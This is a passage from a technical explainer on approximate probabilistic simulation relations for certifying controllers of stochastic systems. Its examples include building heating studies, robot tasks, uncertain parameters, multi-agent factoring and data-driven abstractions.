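A better interface, u₂ = u₁ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂), removes most of this loss. The concrete model then moves to 0.5x₁ + u₁ + e, which is the abstraction's next state plus the new noise. Each step removes the previous gap, so ε is r instead of 2r. The cutoff can now be 0.5, and the guaranteed probability for the same task rises from 0.88 to more than 0.99999. But the concrete model needs some spare control, here up to 0.25 in either direction. Haesaert and colleagues use a correction of this kind in one of their building studies.

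The correction also removes the need for stability. If the coefficient were 1.2 instead of 0.5, using the same action in both models would let the gap grow without limit. The interface u₂ = u₁ + 1.2(x₁ − x₂) still gives ε = r if the actuators are strong enough.

### Chains of abstractions

A general theorem justifies adding the errors of the two stages. If one relation links model 1 to model 2 with errors ε_a and δ_a, and another links model 2 to model 3 with errors ε_b and δ_b, then model 1 and model 3 are related with errors ε_a + ε_b and δ_a + δ_b. An engineer can therefore simplify a model in stages, for instance by removing state variables and then noise, and analyse each stage separately.

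The combined relation pairs x₁ with x₃ if some state x₂ of the middle model is related to both. The output errors add because the distance from the first output to the third is at most the sum of the distances to the middle one. For the probabilities, one joins the two couplings at the middle model: draw its next state, and then draw the other two conditional on it. The outer pair can leave the combined relation only if at least one of the two links breaks, and the probability of that is at most δ_a + δ_b. The interfaces combine by applying one after the other. (On a continuum, the proof also needs a measurable rule for picking the middle state, and the paper takes its existence for granted.)

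A smaller total would not hold in general, because in the 101-state ladder from Spork and colleagues, the hundred links add up to exactly the difference between the two ends.

### Agreement with approximate bisimulation

With ε = 0, the relation is close to the approximate bisimulation of 2014, which compares probabilities on closed sets. Haesaert and colleagues consider equivalence relations, which sort the states of both models into classes. They prove that, under certain conditions, two distributions differ by at most δ on every measurable closed set if and only if they have a δ-lifting. Every class must contain states of both models, and the maps from states to classes must be measurable. The quotient space, in which each class is a single point, must also be Polish. This roughly means that it has a distance with no missing limit points and a countable set of points that come arbitrarily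 close to all the others.

Under a δ-lifting, the two next states are in different classes with probability at most δ, so the probabilities of landing in any union of classes differ by at most δ. Conversely, given this bound, one can construct a δ-lifting by first coupling the classes, giving each class as much shared probability as both distributions allow, and then drawing a state from each chosen class. In the finite example with 4/5 and 1/5, the shared probability is 4/5 for one class and 1/6 for the other, for a total of 29/30, so δ = 1/30 again.

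A grid with finitely many cells has a finite quotient space, which is always Polish. The 2014 construction therefore fits the theorem, with the basic facts as outputs and the same action in both models. Requiring a Polish quotient space excludes relations such as one that pairs two real numbers whenever their difference is rational.

The theorem doesn't apply to relations based on distance, such as "at most 0.4 apart", because small gaps add up and the relation doesn't sort states into classes. On the real line, the only sets closed under that relation are the empty set and the whole space, so any two kernels pass the closed-set test with δ = 0. A coupling still has to place the next states within 0.4 of each other. The counterexample that Bian and Abate found for the 2014 definition doesn't affect the 2017 one, because its two new states move to opposite ends of the ladder, which are unrelated,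 so no coupling gives a δ below 1. Bian and Abate use a stricter test instead of the 2014 definition. By a theorem that Volker Strassen published in 1965, if a relation contains all its limit points, a coupling with error δ exists exactly when the stricter test holds with the same δ.

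## How tight the guarantees are and how the method has been extended

Haesaert and colleagues tested their 2017 relation on two models of heated buildings. For one, an office, they proved that a controller keeps the temperature in range with probability at least 0.68. In simulations, the controller succeeded 99.9% of the time. One can calculate from their figures how much each step of the method contributes to this gap.

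### The office study

The office model has five state variables: four temperatures in the building and its walls, and the difference between the outdoor temperature and the forecast. The output is the deviation of the indoor air temperature from its nominal value. The controller should keep this deviation below 0.5 °C for half an hour (six five-minute steps) while ten occupants, sunshine and the weather disturb the temperature at random. The grid tool FAUST² gave no tight guarantee for the full model, so Haesaert and colleagues first built four smaller models.

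All four come from balanced truncation, a standard method that keeps the combinations of variables with the most influence on how inputs affect outputs. Two are reductions of the office model itself. For the other two, Haesaert and colleagues added a feedback loop to the office model before reducing it. The loop suppresses whatever the heater can correct, so the reduced model mostly describes what the heater can't correct, and the interface function handles the rest. This made a large difference to ε:

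| Reduced model | State variables | Feedback added first | ε for δ = 0.1 | ε for δ = 0.01 | Safe range left for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no | 0.735 | 0.982 | none |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.153 | 0.201 | ±0.299 °C |
| 3 | 1 | no | 1.175 | 1.575 | none |
| 4 | 1 | yes | 0.360 | 0.415 | ±0.085 °C |

The theorem narrows the range by ε on each side, so models 1 and 3 can't be used to certify anything at δ = 0.01. Haesaert and colleagues therefore continued with model 2.

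To compute ε, they follow the gap g = x₂ − Px₁, where the matrix P turns a reduced state into a full one. The interface function includes a correction proportional to this gap. The next gap is then

g′ = Fg + Gw + Hu₁,

where w is the noise, which both models share. The matrix F describes how the gap evolves under the correction, while G and H measure how differently noise and heating act on the two models.

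The relation contains the pairs of states whose gap g satisfies gᵀMg ≤ ε². For a suitable matrix M, these gaps form an ellipsoid, and the outputs of every pair in the relation are at most ε apart. Choosing δ fixes a cutoff that the size of the noise exceeds with probability δ. It is then enough that g′ stays in the ellipsoid for every g in it, every noise value w of size below the cutoff and every permitted action u₁. The S-procedure replaces this requirement with a single matrix inequality, and standard software searches for the smallest ε that satisfies it. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, so the resulting ε may be larger than it has to be.

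The heating term Hu₁ prevents ε from reaching zero. Even at δ = 1, where the noise is ignored, ε is 0.014 for model 2 and 0.184 for model 4. Haesaert and colleagues limited the abstraction's heating corrections to 20% of full power to keep Hu₁ small.

### From 99.9% to 0.68

FAUST² used 26 million grid points and took less than 20 minutes to find a policy for model 2. It computed a probability of 0.8412 that the model stays within ±0.299 °C for six steps. Subtracting the grid error of 0.0983 leaves 0.7429. The relation lowers this by γ = 1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.0585, so the certified probability for the office is 0.6844.

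Haesaert and colleagues then ran 100,000 simulations. The reduced model stayed within the narrower range in 85.8% of them, and the office model stayed within the full half-degree range in 99.9%. Of the gap of about 0.315 between 0.999 and 0.684, the narrower range accounts for 0.141, the grid for 0.115 and γ for 0.059.

The office model stayed within the narrow range in 86.1% of runs, almost as often as the reduced model did. This suggests that their outputs were usually much less than 0.2 °C apart, but ε has to bound the difference even for the worst sequence of noise below the cutoff. Choosing δ = 0.001 would reduce γ to 0.006 but also narrow the range to ±0.262 °C.

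Starting at the edge of the narrow range made little difference. The certified probability was 0.6704, and the office model stayed safe in 99.87% of runs.

Balanced truncation also often produces variables with no physical meaning, which engineers can't use to trace a fault. Haesaert, Cauchi and Abate (2017), in *Certified policy synthesis for general Markov decision processes*, instead simplify models by leaving out particular physical effects. Their most detailed model describes two teaching rooms at Oxford with seven temperatures, two for the rooms and five for walls. They also built a toolbox that computes ε and δ for a pair of models and refines a policy from one to the other. It handles safety over a fixed number of steps, as in the office study.

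### Long horizons

In the other building study, Haesaert and colleagues modelled two heated zones and the ambient temperature. Their abstraction keeps only the two zone temperatures and has no noise. The controller must bring the zones from 16 and 14 °C to between 20.5 and 21 °C and keep them there. The interface function cancels the previous gap at each step, so only that step's noise separates the two models. Haesaert and colleagues chose ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073. Whenever the gap exceeds ε, the controller resets the abstract state and continues.

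In a simulation of 200 steps, the gap exceeded ε four times, whereas δ = 0.073 gives an expected number of at most about 15. The difference is mostly due to a loose δ. Treating the noise as equally strong in all directions gives 0.073, but the noise tends to warm one zone while cooling the other. It is more than twice as strong in that direction as in the direction that warms both. With the noise matrix printed in the paper, the gap exceeds ε with probability about 0.025 per step, which gives an expected five times in 200 steps.

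A tighter δ would not make the guarantee useful, however. With δ = 0.073, γ is 0.53 after ten steps and practically 1 after 200. With δ = 0.025, it is still above 0.99 after 200 steps. These values are realistic, since the pair did leave the relation. The guarantee is weak because the proof does not cover a run after its first exit, even though a reset can correct the controller one step later.

Haesaert and colleagues responded in their work on temporal logic control, which appeared in 2018. They build the error into each step of the computation instead of subtracting γ at the end. For the task of reaching a goal, the recursion on the abstraction is

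V_new(x₁) = max over u₁ of [ ∫ W(x₁′) T₁(dx₁′ | x₁, u₁) − δ ],

where W is 1 in the goal and equals the previous V elsewhere. V starts at zero, and any negative result becomes zero.

Subtracting δ is enough because the next pair of states falls outside the relation with probability at most δ, and the value lost when that happens is at most 1. The subtractions stop once the process reaches the goal. V never decreases from one round to the next and never exceeds 1, so it converges even if the task has no deadline.

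Suppose the abstraction reaches the goal with probability 1/4 at each step, δ is 0.01 and the initial states are related. The recursion converges to V = 1 − 0.01/0.25 = 0.96. The loss of 0.04 is δ times the expected four steps to the goal. The 2017 theorem requires a deadline, and the best choice, 12 steps, guarantees only 0.855.

For tasks with several stages, an automaton runs alongside the model and records which stages are complete. Because of the output error ε, the concrete output may be on the other side of a boundary from the abstract one. The recursion therefore takes the lowest value over all labels within ε of the abstract output.

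The method works for tasks that a finite run can complete, such as "reach the target and stay there for three steps". It doesn't help with staying safe forever, because the deductions never stop and the bound falls to zero within 1/δ steps. The two-zone task has this problem, since the zones must stay in range indefinitely. Slow tasks are also a problem. If the goal in the example were reachable with probability only 0.01 per step, the bound would be zero, although the abstraction is certain to reach the goal eventually.

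Haesaert and colleagues also add δ at each step to get an upper bound on what any concrete policy can achieve. Their published theorem assumes only that the concrete model can match the abstraction, but they prove it by turning concrete policies into abstract ones, which requires the relation in the opposite direction. If the abstraction has only the action "heater off" and the concrete model also has "heater on", the assumption can hold while the bound fails. Even with the right assumption, the bound reaches 1 after 1/δ steps.

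The best way to handle a long horizon is to make δ zero. In one of the 2018 examples, a robot must pick up a package and deliver it without hitting obstacles. The abstraction rounds the robot's position to a grid but uses the same noise, and the interface function cancels the existing gap between the two positions. They then differ only by the latest rounding, which is at most the cell diameter d. With d = 0.6, this gives ε = 0.6 and δ = 0. The grid error only makes the obstacles effectively larger and the targets smaller, and no error accumulates over time.

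This can leave little of the target range. In another example, which also reduces a model from three variables to one, the target range is −2 to 2 and ε is 1.23, so less than 40% of the range remains.

### Parameters known only within a range

All these methods need the exact transition kernel, but in practice many of its parameters are estimates. The office model, for instance, assumes that each person's body heat has a standard deviation of 20%. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) allows for quantities with known limits but no known distribution. It treats such a quantity as a disturbance v chosen by an imaginary opponent, so the kernel becomes T(A | s, u, v).

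Their relation pairs states with the same labels. For every related pair, it must be possible to make the second and fourth of these choices successfully, whatever the first and third are:

1. an action u₁ for the abstraction;
2. an action u₂ for the concrete model;
3. a disturbance v₂ in the concrete model;
4. a disturbance v₁ in the abstraction.

Success means the two next states have a coupling that places them in the relation with probability 1. The order matters because a real controller must act before it can observe the disturbance. The last choice ensures that the opponent in the abstraction can reproduce anything the opponent in the concrete model does.

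The theorem states that every abstract policy can be refined into a policy for the concrete model with at least as high a worst-case probability of success. The result involves no γ and also covers tasks without a deadline. Badings and Abate take the worst case over opponents without memory, which needs correcting for events that depend on the past. For those events, the abstraction's opponent may need memory, because a concrete state can carry information that its cell loses. This makes no difference for reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles.

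The method was tested on a simulated vehicle with four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The abstraction has 320,000 states and 49 actions, and it gives each transition probability as an interval. Each interval covers the probabilities for every concrete state in a cell, so the grid error needs no separate δ.

With exact values for the steering and drag parameters, the certified probability of reaching the goal safely was 0.996. When Badings and Abate assumed only that both parameters were between 0.8 and 0.9, the probability fell to 0.995 and the model grew from 205 million to 354 million transitions. The vehicle succeeded in all 10,000 simulations of each case, but these all used the true value of 0.85 for both parameters, so they didn't test the worst case.

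When the ranges widened to 0.7–1.0, the intervals became so wide that the abstraction was useless. This may be partly because the opponent can pick new parameter values at every step, whereas a real vehicle's steering sensitivity is roughly constant. Modelling a fixed but unknown value would be more accurate but would make the computation much harder. The relation is also exact, with no ε or δ to allow for a small mismatch, and Badings and Abate leave an approximate version to future work.

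### Larger systems and learned models

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, a team that includes Haesaert, avoid a single huge grid by assuming that the agents don't influence each other's motion and have independent noise. Only the shared task connects them. Each agent i has its own small abstraction with errors εᵢ and δᵢ. The joint output error is the largest εᵢ, and the joint probability error for n agents is

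δ = 1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) ⋯ (1 − δₙ),

because every agent has to stay in its own relation.

Wang and colleagues store the value function as a sum of products with one factor per agent, so memory grows with the sum of the grid sizes instead of their product. In return, each agent's policy may use only its own state and the current stage of the task. For 20 agents with 100 cells each, an ordinary table would take 2.4 × 10⁴¹ bytes. One product takes about 16 kilobytes, and they never used more than 476 products in their tests.

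Besides memory, the agents' combined error limits the method. Each of the 20 agents has δᵢ = 0.0717, which makes the joint δ about 0.77, so no guarantee that all of them stay in range can exceed 0.23, even for one step. Finer grids reduce this error. In a delivery task for four robots with eight state variables in total, Wang and colleagues used 1,200 cells per variable, which gave δᵢ = 0.0004 and a joint δ of about 0.003. They certified probabilities of 0.616, 0.615 and 0.162 of completing the task within 20 steps from three sets of starting positions.

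In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues, including Abate, learned the abstraction from observed transitions, without a known kernel. They assume that independent noise acts on each coordinate of the next state, and that the user knows a limit on how fast each coordinate changes with the present state and action.

For each cell and action, they widen every observed next state into a box that contains all the places where the same noise could have sent any state in the cell. They then divide each axis into intervals and count how many boxes lie inside each interval and how many touch it. They apply standard confidence bounds to these two counts to get lower and upper limits on the transition probability. With 95% confidence, all the limits are correct at once, and an exact simulation relation then links the system to the abstraction.

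Treating each axis separately saves a great deal of storage. With 30 intervals on each of four axes, each pair of cell and action needs limits for about 120 intervals instead of 810,000 joint cells. The largest test, which had this size, involved a robot that moves in a plane, with position and velocity as its four state variables. The factored model took 3.4 gigabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes without factoring.

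The certified probability of reaching the goal rose from 0.50 with 1,000 samples per cell and action to 0.87 with 25,000. The larger sample totals about 180 billion transitions, which Nazeri and colleagues could generate by simulation but could hardly collect from a physical robot.

Finite data also can't rule out any transition, so the upper limit on every transition probability is above zero. The worst case therefore includes some chance of leaving the safe set at each step, so the certified probability of staying safe forever is zero, however many samples one collects.
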